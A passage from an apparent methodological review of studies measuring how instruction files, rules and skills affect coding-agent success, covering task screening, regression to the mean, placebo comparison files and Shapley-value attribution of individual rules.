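All twelve models did worse on the against-prior rules, by 3.6 to 7.4 points and by 5.8 on average. These five show the range:

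| Model | Accuracy | AP-Acc | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 overtakes GPT-5.5 on AP-Acc, although differences between neighboring models are too small for the benchmark to resolve.

A language model produced or helped produce about 87% of the verdicts, and replacing it with a different judge changed many of them. The other 13% came from deterministic checks, such as matching a text pattern or running a command. On these checks, the gap was again positive for every model and averaged 13.1 points.

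Both published gaps understate the difference in accuracy between against-prior rules and the other rules, because overall accuracy includes the against-prior rules. If against-prior rules make up a share $w$ of the verdicts, the gap between them and the other rules is the published gap divided by $1 - w$. They account for 52% of all verdicts, so the 5.8-point gap becomes about 12 points. They account for only 19% of the deterministic verdicts, so the 13.1-point gap becomes about 16. The corrected gaps are therefore closer to each other than the published ones.

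The share of this gap that reflects default behavior depends first on the labels, many of which rest on judgment. Only 44.1% of the against-prior verdicts use a label observed in the runs with the rule withheld. Another 46.5% rely on the researchers' earlier annotations, and the origin of the remaining 9.4% is unknown. When Huang and colleagues used only the observed labels, the average gap was 11.8 points with the five-of-nine threshold and 10.2 points when seven builds had to agree. The curated labels therefore don't seem to have created the gap.

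The defaults also come mostly from other models. Seven of the twelve models were not among the probe builds, and their average gap was 5.6 points, against 6.1 for the five that were, so the gap is unlikely to come from labeling and scoring the same models. The labels may still be wrong for individual models. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 rarely wrote a new test file and MiniMax M2 nearly always did, so a rule requiring one would go against GPT-5.2's default and match MiniMax M2's. A majority vote over nine builds gives the rule the same label for both models, and up to four of the nine builds may follow a rule labeled against-prior without being told to.

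Against-prior rules may also be harder to follow for reasons unrelated to defaults. Models may not do something unprompted because it is laborious or easy to forget, and they would then often fail at it when told to do it. The rules also differ in where they appear. Every scored rule in the users' messages was against-prior, and agents followed these rules only 54.5% of the time. Going by the published totals, leaving them out would narrow the gap between against-prior rules and the rest from about 12 points to about 10, so placement explains little of it. Difficulty could explain much more, and the benchmark doesn't control for it.

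Xu and Wu's study of stale instruction files controlled for baseline behavior by testing each convention in both directions. Huang and colleagues could get a similar check by withholding each rule from the same twelve models they scored. Subtracting the adherence rate without the rule from the rate with it would give the instruction's effect for each model and rule. AP-Acc currently measures raw adherence on rules for which the baseline is probably low.

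### Tasks that are always or never solved

When the outcome is task success, an effect of zero can mean either that the model doesn't need the skill for the tasks tested or that the skill doesn't supply what the model is missing. Wang and colleagues cite an evaluation of 49 software-engineering skills in which 39 brought no gain. The first explanation applies to 24 of those, where the agent passed every task with and without the skill. The second applies to the other 15, where the agent passed at the same imperfect rate in both arms.

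The distinction between ceiling and floor effects matters when pruning instructions. One published rule drops a skill when its gain is within 10 points of zero. Wang and colleagues applied that rule to their own data for four models. For each model, it removed more than half of the skills for tasks on which the model did badly with or without the skill. These skills might have needed repair, but the rule treated them the same way as skills the model no longer needs.

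A task can also be at the floor because it is broken. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) looked at 639 tasks written for a benchmark of command-line work and found 125 with no honest pass. The pass rate alone can't show whether the agents lacked the ability or the task was faulty. Running the known solution through the tests catches some faulty tasks. Bug counts also have a floor, since an instruction meant to prevent bugs can't reduce them if the baseline code has none.

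Tasks whose outcomes never change dilute the average effect. If a file can change the outcome on a share $s$ of the tasks and its average effect on those is $\tau_s$, its average effect over all tasks is $s\tau_s$. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. In their pilot runs, the agent always solved 47% of the tasks and never solved 27%, whatever rules it had. A file that raised success by 15 points on the remaining 26% would raise the overall rate by only 3.9 points.

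Dilution makes the effect smaller but not harder to detect in a paired design. Adding 100 tasks that the agent always solves to the first section's invented 50-task study would cut the gain from 12 points to 4. McNemar's test would still give p = 0.15 because the discordant pairs would be the same, so the money spent on running the extra tasks would be wasted.

### Screening for borderline tasks

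Researchers avoid this problem by screening tasks. They first run the agent on a large pool, then use only the tasks it sometimes solves and sometimes fails in the experiment. Zhang and colleagues ran all 500 tasks three times with no rules and kept the 58 that the agent solved once or twice. That is about 12%, compared with 26% in their pilot, possibly because the pilot included runs with different rules, which gave each task more chances to produce a mixed result.

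*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar filter to rank agents with fewer tasks, keeping tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70%. The filter needs enough tasks in that range to work, and SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, had only four.

Three runs screen tasks imprecisely. If the agent's true success rate on a task is $p$, the task passes the screen, with one or two successes in three runs, with probability $3p(1-p)$. A task with a 50% success rate passes 75% of the time, so the screen rejects a quarter of the ideal tasks. A task with a 90% or 10% success rate still passes 27% of the time. The 30–70% baseline pass rate that Zhang and colleagues report for their 58 tasks is the rate in three runs, and the true rates must vary more widely.

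A task that an agent fails in every baseline run is often one it would solve if given more runs. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks without changing anything. The agent never solved 83 of them and always solved 10. An agent that solves a task one time in ten will fail all eight runs 43% of the time, so some of the 83 were probably within its reach.

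More seriously, a screen based on the baseline alone throws out tasks that fail without the file but would succeed with it. If a file contains the one fact a task depends on, the agent fails every baseline run, and the screen discards the task on which the file would have helped most.

In one SkillsBench task, the agent must detect intrusions in network data. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the pass rate was zero without skills and 81.5% with them. On another task, which involves replaying a cache, the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 94.4%. A three-run baseline screen would have dropped the first task and almost certainly the second. Screening also discards tasks that the agent always solves, where a bad file could lower the pass rate the most.

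Zhang and colleagues report that the tasks they screened out behaved the same under all conditions, and that the screening therefore hid no damage. This is reassuring for the rules they tested, which were general advice such as keeping changes small. But they deliberately excluded project-specific rules, which made up 64.9% of the rules they collected from GitHub and are the most likely to help an agent complete a task it otherwise always fails.

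One alternative is to screen tasks under every arm. Khatri ran Codex on each of 84 candidate tasks once with no guidance, once with the full file and once with the wiki, then looked for tasks with mixed results. This procedure can keep tasks that the agent solves only with guidance or fails only with guidance. Researchers can also add a random sample of the always-solved and never-solved tasks to the experiment and weight each group by its share of the original pool. This requires more runs, but it gives an estimate for the whole pool instead of only the borderline tasks.

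Whichever screen they use, researchers should say which tasks the effect applies to. Zhang and colleagues' best rule files raised success by 13.8 percentage points on the 58 tasks, or eight more tasks solved. If the rule files don't change success on the other 442 tasks, the gain over the full benchmark is 1.6 points.

### Regression to the mean and fresh baseline runs

Screening selects tasks partly for their true difficulty and partly for chance results in the screening run. Those chance results don't carry over to the next run, so the selected tasks' measured success rates drift back toward their true rates, an effect called regression to the mean.

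Suppose a pool has 100 tasks that an agent solves 90% of the time and 100 that it solves 50% of the time. A researcher runs the agent three times on each task and keeps the tasks it solves once or twice. On average, that keeps 27 of the easier tasks and 75 of the harder ones. The easier tasks were kept because the agent happened to fail them more often than it usually does. The agent's success rate on the 102 selected tasks is about 54% in the screening runs and about 61% when it runs them again with nothing changed.

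A researcher who used the screening runs as the baseline and made new runs only with the file would therefore see a 7-point gain from a file that has no effect. Running both arms again after screening and excluding the screening runs from the analysis avoids this error.

Developers can make the same mistake with a single task. An agent fails, the developer adds a rule to prevent the failure, and the next run succeeds. If the agent solves that task 60% of the time without the rule, the next run had a 60% chance of succeeding anyway.

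Results drifted between runs in Zhang and colleagues' data. They selected 17 tasks that the agent solved reliably and ran them again with no rules, and the agent solved 15 (88.2%). A rule with no effect could therefore seem to make the agent fail about two of those tasks. On the 58 borderline tasks, the baseline was 50.0% in an experiment with one run per task and 60.3% in another that averaged three runs per task. With so few tasks, chance alone could produce this 10.3-point difference. But the difference is at least as large as the gain the study reports for five of its seven rule files, so how much the files appear to help depends heavily on which baseline they are compared with.

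Picking the best of several candidates has the same effect as picking tasks. Nguyen tested changes to the small coding agent, then retested three that had led their initial tests by 1.0 to 6.2 points. On new tasks, two scored slightly below the unchanged agent. The third gained 4.1 points but missed the significance threshold Nguyen had set in advance. A developer who writes five versions of an instruction file and keeps the best should also expect its advantage to shrink, and should measure it again on tasks not used to choose it.

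### Borderline tasks differ by agent

Tasks that were hard for one of Khatri's two agents were mostly hard for the other. Over the 15 tasks that both attempted, the rank correlation between their pass rates was 0.75. The agents overlapped much less on which tasks were borderline, and six tasks had mixed results for only one agent. On one pull request from the package manager pdm, Claude Code passed four of nine runs and Codex passed none. On another, Claude Code passed all nine and Codex passed six.

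Khatri concludes that researchers should screen tasks separately for each agent. Khatri's own screening used only Codex, so the four tasks it added were not necessarily informative for Claude Code. On these tasks, Codex passed 58% of its runs without guidance and 42% in each of the other two arms. These results show no sign of a benefit from guidance, but with 12 runs per arm, the difference is only two runs.

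Some of the disagreement between the agents is probably noise. If two agents both solve a task 95% of the time, each has a 37% chance of failing at least once in nine runs, so there is a 47% chance that exactly one of them looks borderline even though they are equally good at the task. The advice to screen per agent is still sound, because a task that is borderline for one agent may not be for another. But the agents probably differ on fewer than six of the 15 tasks.

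### Measured effects expire

A new model changes the baseline, and the effect of an instruction can change with it. In *SkillDuet*, Ji, Dong and colleagues (2026) observed this while training a small model, Qwen3-4B. They extracted a set of skills from its attempts at simulated household tasks, then trained it on those tasks for 150 steps. At each step, they compared its success with and without the skills, whose text never changed.

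| Training steps | Average gain from the fixed skills |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | +27.0 points |
| 51–100 | +9.6 points |
| 101–150 | −2.0 points |

The model was being trained on the same tasks that the skills described, so the skills lost value faster than a general instruction file probably would between two releases of a commercial model.

Comparisons between models show the same pattern, with exceptions. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) gave six models the same spreadsheet skill, which added 1.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9.5 for the smaller Qwen3.5-35B. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) also found that skills had a larger relative effect on the smaller models in several families. In SkillsBench, skills added 11.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 8.4 for its successor, Opus 4.8, in the same harness. But Li and colleagues found a gain of only 4.1 points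 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which had the lowest baseline. A weak model may be unable to use the advice even when it has plenty of room to improve.

Wang and colleagues judged whether each of their four models could do without each skill. The verdicts for any two models differed on 14% to 23% of the skills, while rerunning the same model changed only 5% to 9% of the verdicts. A weaker model may still benefit from a skill that a stronger one can do without, and sometimes the stronger model is the one that benefits. General ability is therefore a poor guide to which instructions a model no longer needs.

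Zhang and colleagues argue that training will teach models general coding style and process but can't teach them prohibitions that reflect an organization's own priorities, so they expect those prohibitions to stay useful longer. This is plausible for arbitrary local conventions, which a model can't learn in training. It is less convincing for the rule against refactoring unrelated code, which helped most in their study. Many teams want that rule, so model developers could well train models to follow it. The study tested only one model, so it can't show which rules will stay useful.

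After a model upgrade, a developer can start by rerunning only the baseline arm. The tasks and scoring already exist, and Wang and colleagues estimate that reusing them makes assessing a new model 61% cheaper than starting from scratch. If the new model follows a rule in all of 30 runs without being given it, including the rule would probably improve compliance very little. A model that breaks the rule in one run out of ten, on average, would have only about a 4% chance of completing 30 runs without a violation.

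## Placebo files and the removal of single rules

Comparing an agent's results with and without an instruction file can't show whether the file's rules changed the result or whether any page of coding advice would have done the same. This matters to a developer who wants to shorten or improve the file, but not to one who only wants to know whether to keep the whole file.

To separate these explanations, researchers either replace the whole file with a comparison file that shares some of its properties, or remove one rule at a time and leave the rest in place.

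### What a comparison file can rule out

| Comparison file | What it shares with the real file | What a better result for the real file rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text of equal length | Length and format | Any long file would have worked as well |
| Random rules from other projects | Length, format and the general subject of coding | Any set of coding rules would have worked as well |
| Rules for the wrong domain | The detail and coherence of a real file | Any detailed technical guidance would have worked as well |
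| The real file with its sentences shuffled | Every sentence | The same sentences in any order would have worked as well |

A shuffled file tests only order and structure. It still contains every rule, so if an agent performs as well with it as with the original, the content may be responsible for the whole effect.

A study that runs the real file, a placebo file and no file on the same tasks can split the total effect into two parts:

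$$p_{\text{file}} - p_{\text{none}} = (p_{\text{placebo}} - p_{\text{none}}) + (p_{\text{file}} - p_{\text{placebo}}).$$

Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, did this with 31 public skills for web development. They put each skill's main text directly into the prompt for projects it suited, which gave 117 pairings of skill and project. The placebo was a skill for an unrelated technology whose length was within 5% of the real one. The outcome was the share of tasks solved within two attempts, and the table shows changes in percentage points:

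| Model | Real skill vs. none | Placebo vs. none | Real skill vs. placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

Yang and Fan conclude that the extra length distracts Sonnet 4 and Qwen3, while the content misleads GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek. The evidence for distraction is stronger, since the 95% intervals for the placebo's effect on Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 exclude zero. The content effects for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek are barely larger than Sonnet 4's −0.9, which the researchers treat as not significant. The placebo also measures more than the effect of length, because a skill for the wrong technology adds irrelevant instructions that a model might try to follow.

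Placebo text on an unrelated subject avoids giving the model wrong coding advice. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) used placebo skills about setting up office supplies, each within 1% of the real skill's length in tokens. Huang chose coherent guidance because random strings could distract a model in ways that no real file would. Over 56 data tasks and nine model configurations, the pass rate was 68.3% with no skill, 67.5% with the real skill and 66.9% with the placebo. The real skill scored 0.6 points higher than the placebo, with a 95% interval of −2.2 to +3.4, so a large benefit from the content is unlikely. But the models answered in a single reply without tools, so the result may not carry over to agents.

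Placebos can also produce large gains. İşcan (2026), in *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, tested a skill that tells a model to treat its code as a scientific conjecture and try to refute it, following the philosopher Karl Popper. A very small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, made eight attempts at each of 164 programming problems. At least one attempt passed on 34.8% of the problems with no skill, 56.7% with the full skill, 56.7% with only the skill's headings, and 54.3% with general programming advice of the same length. A reader who saw only the first two results would have attributed the 22-point gain to Popper's method.

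İşcan attributes the gain to the structure of the prompt, which is plausible, but the placebo contained programming advice that may explain its result just as well. A neutral text would have helped separate the two explanations. The comparison between the full skill and its headings does not rule out a content effect either. The two arms gave different results on 24 problems, so a difference of about 6 points in either direction remains possible.

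An on-topic placebo can prompt a model to use knowledge it already has. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, tested a published skill for the Associated Press's news style. Their placebo gave general advice on news writing but stated none of the rules that the tests graded. Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 9 of 44 tasks with the placebo and 1 without it. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL passed 8 of 68 with it and none without it. The researchers think the placebo led the models to treat the task as newsroom work and apply conventions they had learned in training, but the experiment can't confirm this.

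Not all of the placebos helped. One made almost no difference in data processing, where Haiku passed 98 of 209 tasks with it and 97 without it. In a set of math problems, placebos describing general work habits seemed to lower the pass rate for both models. Because a placebo can have its own effect, the experiment should keep the no-file arm to measure it.

The choice of placebo depends on the question. An off-topic file tests whether length and format are enough to produce the effect, while an on-topic file tests whether the specific rules add anything to a reminder of the subject. A study that uses both can distinguish the effects of length and format, the reminder, and the rules themselves.

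In a placebo experiment, the agent also has to read the placebo, and all arms have to run over the same period. Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, gave 20 useless suggestions to a tool that tests new rules and skills before keeping them. The tool kept none, but the agent had never opened the suggestions, so the test couldn't show what the tool would do with useless text that the agent reads. Chettupalli and Dingari simulated a comparison in which the no-skill results came from an older version of the model. Every statistical test they tried then approved a useless skill in 65% to 99% of cases, because the model's improvement looked like an effect of the skill.

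### Seven rule files that all seemed to help

Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to rule files for coding agents. They collected 679 rule files from GitHub, containing 25,532 rules, and ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 more than 5,000 times. They concluded that almost any rules help, and that prohibitions help more than positive instructions.

The first experiment had one arm with no rules and seven with different kinds of rule file, including random rules, rules curated by experts and rules for the wrong domain. The agent attempted each of the 58 borderline tasks from SWE-bench Verified once per arm. In the table, "helped" counts tasks that the agent solved with the rules but not without them, and "hurt" counts the reverse.

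| Rules in the file | Tasks solved | Helped | Hurt | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | | | |
| Random | 63.8% | 12 | 4 | 0.077 |
| Curated by experts | 63.8% | 14 | 6 | 0.115 |
| Popular | 60.3% | 18 | 12 | 0.361 |
| From the wrong domain | 58.6% | 15 | 10 | 0.424 |
| From the matching domain | 56.9% | 11 | 7 | 0.481 |
| Shuffled | 56.9% | 13 | 9 | 0.523 |
| Left in their original format | 56.9% | 15 | 11 | 0.556 |

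The p-values come from McNemar's exact test. Random rules changed the result on 16 tasks, 12 for the better and 4 for the worse. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be 0.077, which is the two-sided p-value. The curated rules also had a net gain of eight tasks, but they helped on 14 and hurt on 6. That split is less uneven, so its p-value is higher.

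Zhang and colleagues conclude from these results that having rules helps, since all seven files beat the baseline. They also conclude that the content of the rules hardly matters, since random rules did as well as curated ones and wrong-domain rules did as well as matching ones. They suggest that rule files work by priming, where structured text about coding makes the model more careful, whatever the rules are. They advise developers that having rules matters more than how the rules are worded.

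### Testing the priming explanation

None of the seven files differs significantly from the baseline. Zhang and colleagues instead rely on a sign test, which asks how often all seven comparisons would favor the rules if each were a fair coin toss. The answer is (1/2)⁷, or 0.008. (This is a one-sided value. The two-sided value, which would match their McNemar tests, is 0.016.)

A sign test requires independent comparisons, and these seven all use the same 58 baseline runs. If the agent happened to do badly in those runs, every file would look helpful. If rules have no effect, the eight arms are repetitions of the same experiment, and each is equally likely to have the lowest score. The baseline would then come last about one time in eight, so the appropriate p-value is about 0.125.

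Another test in the paper supports the same conclusion. Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two arms, gives p = 0.70 for all eight arms together. If this were evidence that the rule files are equivalent to each other, it would also be evidence that they are equivalent to having no rules.

The baseline runs may well have scored low by chance. A second experiment in the study varied the number of rules from 0 to 50, and its zero-rule arm gave a baseline of 60.3% on these tasks, with a reported three runs per task.

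The seven rule files in the first experiment average 59.6%, slightly below the second baseline of 60.3%. The best files beat that baseline by 3.5 points, or two tasks. A compromise is to combine the two baselines, which gives 55.2% if they are weighted equally and 57.8% if they are weighted by the reported number of runs. The average gain is then 4.4 or 1.8 points, compared with 9.6 over the first baseline alone.

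The abstract reports stable pass rates "across rule counts from 0 to 50" as evidence that harm doesn't accumulate as rules are added. But the same stability is evidence against priming, which should have made the pass rate jump between no rules and a few. In a third experiment on 58 tasks, files with ten rules, either all of one type or mixed, averaged 59.3%, again no better than the 60.3% without rules.

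A later experiment on 35 tasks gives further evidence against priming. It included five arms with no rules, ten with a single rule, and five with a pair of rules. Another arm had all 18 rules from a set the researchers had written. Averaging the published rates gives:

| Rules given | Arms | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 72.0% |
| 1 | 10 | 67.1% |
| 2 | 5 | 64.6% |
| 18 | 1 | 65.7% |

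The differences are small enough to be chance, but they are in the opposite direction from what the priming explanation predicts. A separate paper, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), reports that one of four agents lost a third of its hidden-test score when given a rules file, so having a file does not reliably help either.

Another problem with the claim that content doesn't matter is the small number of tasks. Agents solved 63.8% of the 58 tasks with random rules and the same share with curated rules, but equal scores on so few tasks are weak evidence of equal effects. If the outcomes differed on 20 tasks, which is typical of the comparisons in the table, a 95% interval for the difference would run from about −15 to +15 percentage points, so curated rules could be much better or much worse than random ones. Supporting a claim of no difference would require an equivalence test like Khatri's,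 with enough tasks to rule out any difference that matters.

The comparison files were also quite similar to each other. Random rules from GitHub are still real software advice, and a random file may well include versions of the curated rules. The shuffled file tests only the effect of order. None of the seven files was neutral, and all of them left out project-specific rules, whose content is the most likely to matter. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing full files with a single sentence such as "follow best practices", which would be a fairer test of priming.

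### Removing one rule at a time

Leave-one-out removal starts from the complete file and creates one arm for each rule, with only that rule missing. If success falls when the rule is gone, the rule was helping. This differs from adding the rule to an empty file, because the other rules remain and may already require the same behavior.

Zhang and colleagues used this method on their set of 18 general rules. With all 18, the agent solved 23 of the 35 tasks (65.7%). Removing any one of 11 rules changed this by at most one task. The other seven were:

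| Rule removed | Change in tasks solved | Change in success | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not refactor unrelated code | −7 | −20.0 points | 0.016 |
| Do not install new dependencies | −3 | −8.6 points | 0.508 |
| Do not modify unrelated files | −2 | −5.7 points | 0.688 |
| Preserve backward compatibility | +3 | +8.6 points | 0.508 |
| Handle relevant edge cases | +4 | +11.4 points | 0.289 |
| Read existing test files | +5 | +14.3 points | 0.227 |
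| Follow the existing code style | +5 | +14.3 points | 0.180 |

All three rules whose removal hurt are prohibitions, and the four whose removal helped are positive directives. The paper's title, *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, refers to this pattern.

Only the rule against refactoring has a p-value below 0.05. Its p-value of 0.016 and net change of seven tasks imply that, without the rule, the agent failed seven tasks it had solved with it and solved no new ones. However, this is the smallest of 18 p-values. If no rule had any effect and the 18 tests were independent, at least one would reach p = 0.016 up to a quarter of the time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result would not survive a strict correction for multiple comparisons, and they base their argument on the pattern across rules.

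The pattern deserves some weight. Five of the 18 rules are prohibitions, and randomly assigning three "helpful" and four "harmful" labels to the rules would produce a split this clean only about 0.6% of the time.

But the split is clean only because the researchers ignored changes below 5 points. Each task is worth 2.9 points, so this threshold excludes one-task changes but keeps two-task changes. Without it, three positive directives join the helpful group (make minimal changes, keep functions concise, use good names) and two prohibitions join the harmful group (don't add type stubs, don't change the build configuration). A rank test on all 18 effects, which needs no threshold, gives p of roughly 0.13. Ignoring one-task changes is sensible, since they are mostly noise, but a two-task change, with p = 0.69, isn't much stronger evidence.

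Polarity may also not be the relevant difference. "Preserve backward compatibility" counts as a positive directive, but it means much the same as "do not break backward compatibility". Two of the three helpful prohibitions tell the agent to leave unrelated code alone. SWE-bench tasks call for a small fix and score it with tests, which rewards an agent for staying within the scope of the issue. The results may show that rules about scope help on this benchmark, whatever their grammatical form. In the third experiment, a file of safety rules, the category that includes the prohibitions, solved 60.3% of the tasks, and a file of rules about tools and process solved 63.8%. The difference is only two tasks, but if prohibitions had a strong advantage, the safety file should have scored higher.

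Yang and Fan provide a partial test on other models. They took five pairings in which a skill had helped and removed its prohibitions, its positive rules and its example code in turn. The prohibitions added 3.1 points on average (95% interval −3.3 to +9.8), and the positive rules added 0.0. Yang and Fan also report a test on individual tasks that favors the prohibitions (p = 0.008). This supports the idea that prohibitions are useful, but not the claim that positive directives do harm. On the three models other than Sonnet 4, the positive rules added 4.6 points.

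Zhang and colleagues also tested each rule on its own, on 17 tasks that the agent usually solved. The agent failed at least two of these tasks with 14 of the 18 rules, and failed four with three of the rules. One of those three was the rule against installing dependencies, which had seemed helpful in the removal experiment. Noise is a simpler explanation for this discrepancy, though the rule might also interact with the others. The agent solved only 88.2% of these tasks on the rerun without rules, so chance alone would produce two or more failures for about 11 of the 18 rules, and four or more for two or three.

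Noise also affects removal decisions in practice. Giampieri's tool deletes a rule or skill only if removing it causes no measurable loss. In one test, the tool kept a useless skill that the agent had never opened, because two tasks happened to pass less often without it.

### Redundant rules and Shapley values

Leave-one-out removal misses the effect of rules that duplicate each other. Suppose an agent's instructions include "run the tests before you finish" and "never finish with failing tests", and the agent solves 60% of tasks with either rule or both, but 40% with neither. Removing either rule alone leaves success at 60%, so each appears worthless. A developer who deletes both on this evidence lowers success by 20 percentage points.

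The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, handles this case better. It adds the rules one at a time, records how much success rises when each arrives, and averages over every possible order. For rule $i$ in a set of $n$ rules,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(S_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(S_i^{\pi})\right],$$

where $\pi$ is an order, $S_i^{\pi}$ is the set of rules that come before $i$ in that order, and $v$ is the success rate with a given set of rules. With the two duplicate rules, there are two orders:

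| Order | Gain credited to rule A | Gain credited to rule B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20 points | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 20 points |
| Average | 10 points | 10 points |

The two Shapley values add up to the 20 points that the rules contribute together. The leave-one-out values add up to zero here, but in other cases they can add up to too much. If success stays at 40% with either rule alone and reaches 60% only with both, removing either one lowers success by 20 points. The leave-one-out values then add up to 40 points, although the rules together contribute only 20. The Shapley values are again 10 points each.

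A Shapley value of 10 points therefore doesn't show whether a developer can safely delete the rule. In the redundant case, deleting one rule loses none of the benefit, and in the complementary case it loses all of it. Leave-one-out removal is the right test for deciding on a single deletion, as long as the developer measures again before deleting anything else. Shapley values are better for judging how much each part has contributed.

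Larger groups of duplicates are harder to detect. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which three agents supply the same perfect answer, worth 14 points as long as at least one of them is present. Removing one or two of them does not change the score, but each has a Shapley value of 14/3, or about 4.7 points.

Three of Zhang and colleagues' 18 rules tell the agent to limit its changes: make minimal changes, don't refactor unrelated code, and don't modify unrelated files. These overlap, so removing one at a time may understate their combined benefit. Zhang and colleagues tested five pairs of rules separately and together to look for interactions. In the most striking pair, one rule alone lowered success from 71.4% to 54.3%, and adding the other brought it back to 71.4%. They interpret this as one rule compensating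 for the other. But each check combines four success rates from 35 tasks, so chance errors in its result could plausibly have a standard deviation of up to 15 points.

Exact Shapley values require a result for every combination of rules. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) calculates them for five components of an agent's instructions, which have 32 combinations. A file with eighteen rules has 262,144, so larger files need an estimate based on a sample of the orders in which the rules can be added.

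### Deleting text or replacing it with padding

Deleting a rule also shortens the file, so a change in success may be due to either the missing rule or the shorter prompt, which is the placebo problem on a smaller scale.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Skill Worth?*, address this with a method called SkillSV. (They are a different team from the one behind SkillsBench.) SkillSV divides a skill into units, such as single rules, examples and scripts, and estimates two Shapley values for each. One comes from versions of the skill in which missing units are deleted. The other comes from versions in which neutral placeholder text of the same length takes their place. Together they give three quantities:

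- The net effect is the value under deletion, $\phi_{\text{del}}$. It includes both the unit's content and the length it adds.
- The content value is the value under padding, $\phi_{\text{pad}}$. The length stays fixed, so only the content changes.
- The context cost is the difference, $\phi_{\text{pad}} - \phi_{\text{del}}$.

Suppose an agent's score drops 5 points when a rule is replaced with padding, but only 1 point when the rule is deleted. The rule's content raises the score by 5 points, but its length lowers it by 4. Someone who saw only the net effect might delete the rule, when a shorter version could keep most of the benefit.

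This interpretation assumes, as Li and colleagues state, that the placeholder has no effect beyond that of its length. The placebo studies give reason to doubt this in some cases. An irrelevant skill lowered Sonnet 4's results, and general advice about journalism raised Haiku's. A placeholder that distracts the model makes the real text look more valuable than it is, and one that helps the model has the opposite effect. Testing two or three placeholders would show how much the choice of placeholder affects the results.

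Removing a rule can also break the text that remains. If one rule says "use the staging script described above" and the experiment deletes the description, the result measures how the agent copes with a broken file. SkillSV therefore records which units depend on others and never keeps a unit without the ones it depends on. It also adds units from the same section together, so the agent doesn't see scattered fragments of several sections.

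Testing ten orders of a 50-unit skill on 40 tasks, with both deletion and padding, would take 40,800 runs. SkillSV reduces this number by testing each order on a small group of tasks, often eight, and using the same tasks at every step so that differences in difficulty cancel. It also stops an order early once the partial skill scores about as well as the full one, and gives the remaining units no credit for that order. By the paper's formula, these changes reduce the total to about 1,900 runs.

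Li and colleagues tested SkillSV with GPT-5.5 on four benchmarks. In artificial skills with known redundant and complementary pairs, SkillSV assigned the expected values, while leave-one-out removal assigned the redundant pair a value of zero. They found the same problem in a real spreadsheet skill, where removing either of two similar units barely changed the score but removing both clearly lowered it.

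They also checked whether the values of all units add up to the skill's total benefit. On the spreadsheet benchmark, the skill's content raised success by 50.0 points, while the SkillSV values summed to 47.9 and the leave-one-out values to −50.0. The close SkillSV sum doesn't show that the method divides the credit well, because the gains along any order add up to the total by construction, apart from what early stopping leaves out. The leave-one-out sum is also very noisy, with a 95% interval from −150 to +50 points.

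A more useful test was to remove units in order of estimated value, lowest first, and score the shortened skills on new tasks. Skills pruned by SkillSV kept their performance longer than those pruned by leave-one-out removal, though the average advantage was small. In a separate test, a model rewrote each skill using the SkillSV report and kept 69% of the text on average. Success fell by an average of 1.3 points over the four benchmarks. Li and colleagues call this compression lossless because no single change was significant, but the intervals extend to losses of 5 points on the spreadsheet tasks and more than 14 on one set of math problems.

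## Skills the agent may or may not read

A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of work, with its main text in a file called SKILL.md. At the start of a session, the harness shows the agent only the skill's name and a short description. The agent opens the rest if it decides the skill applies, which keeps prompts short when a developer has installed dozens of skills.

Whether the agent can choose to read a skill changes what an experiment measures. Yang and Fan pasted each skill into the prompt, so the agent always received the text. In ordinary use, installing a skill only makes it available to the agent. If the agent then performs the same with and without the skill, the advice may be useless or the agent may never have opened it. Khatri's wiki arm had the same ambiguity.

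Agents differ widely in how often they open skills. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) offered two models the same 83 skills in Codex. GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 audits and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none. Li and colleagues found in SkillsBench that agents opened at least one of a task's skills in 46% to 99% of runs, depending on the model and harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 90% of runs in Google's own harness and 54% in OpenHands.

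A single log shows whether the agent opened the skill in that trial, but not how often it opens the skill across trials. *Skill Roulette* (2026) repeats trials with identical inputs to estimate that rate, and measures it separately from task completion. An agent that opens a skill may still not follow it. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, treats seeing a skill, retrieving it, loading it, following it and completing the task as separate things to measure.

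### The effect of offering and the effect of using

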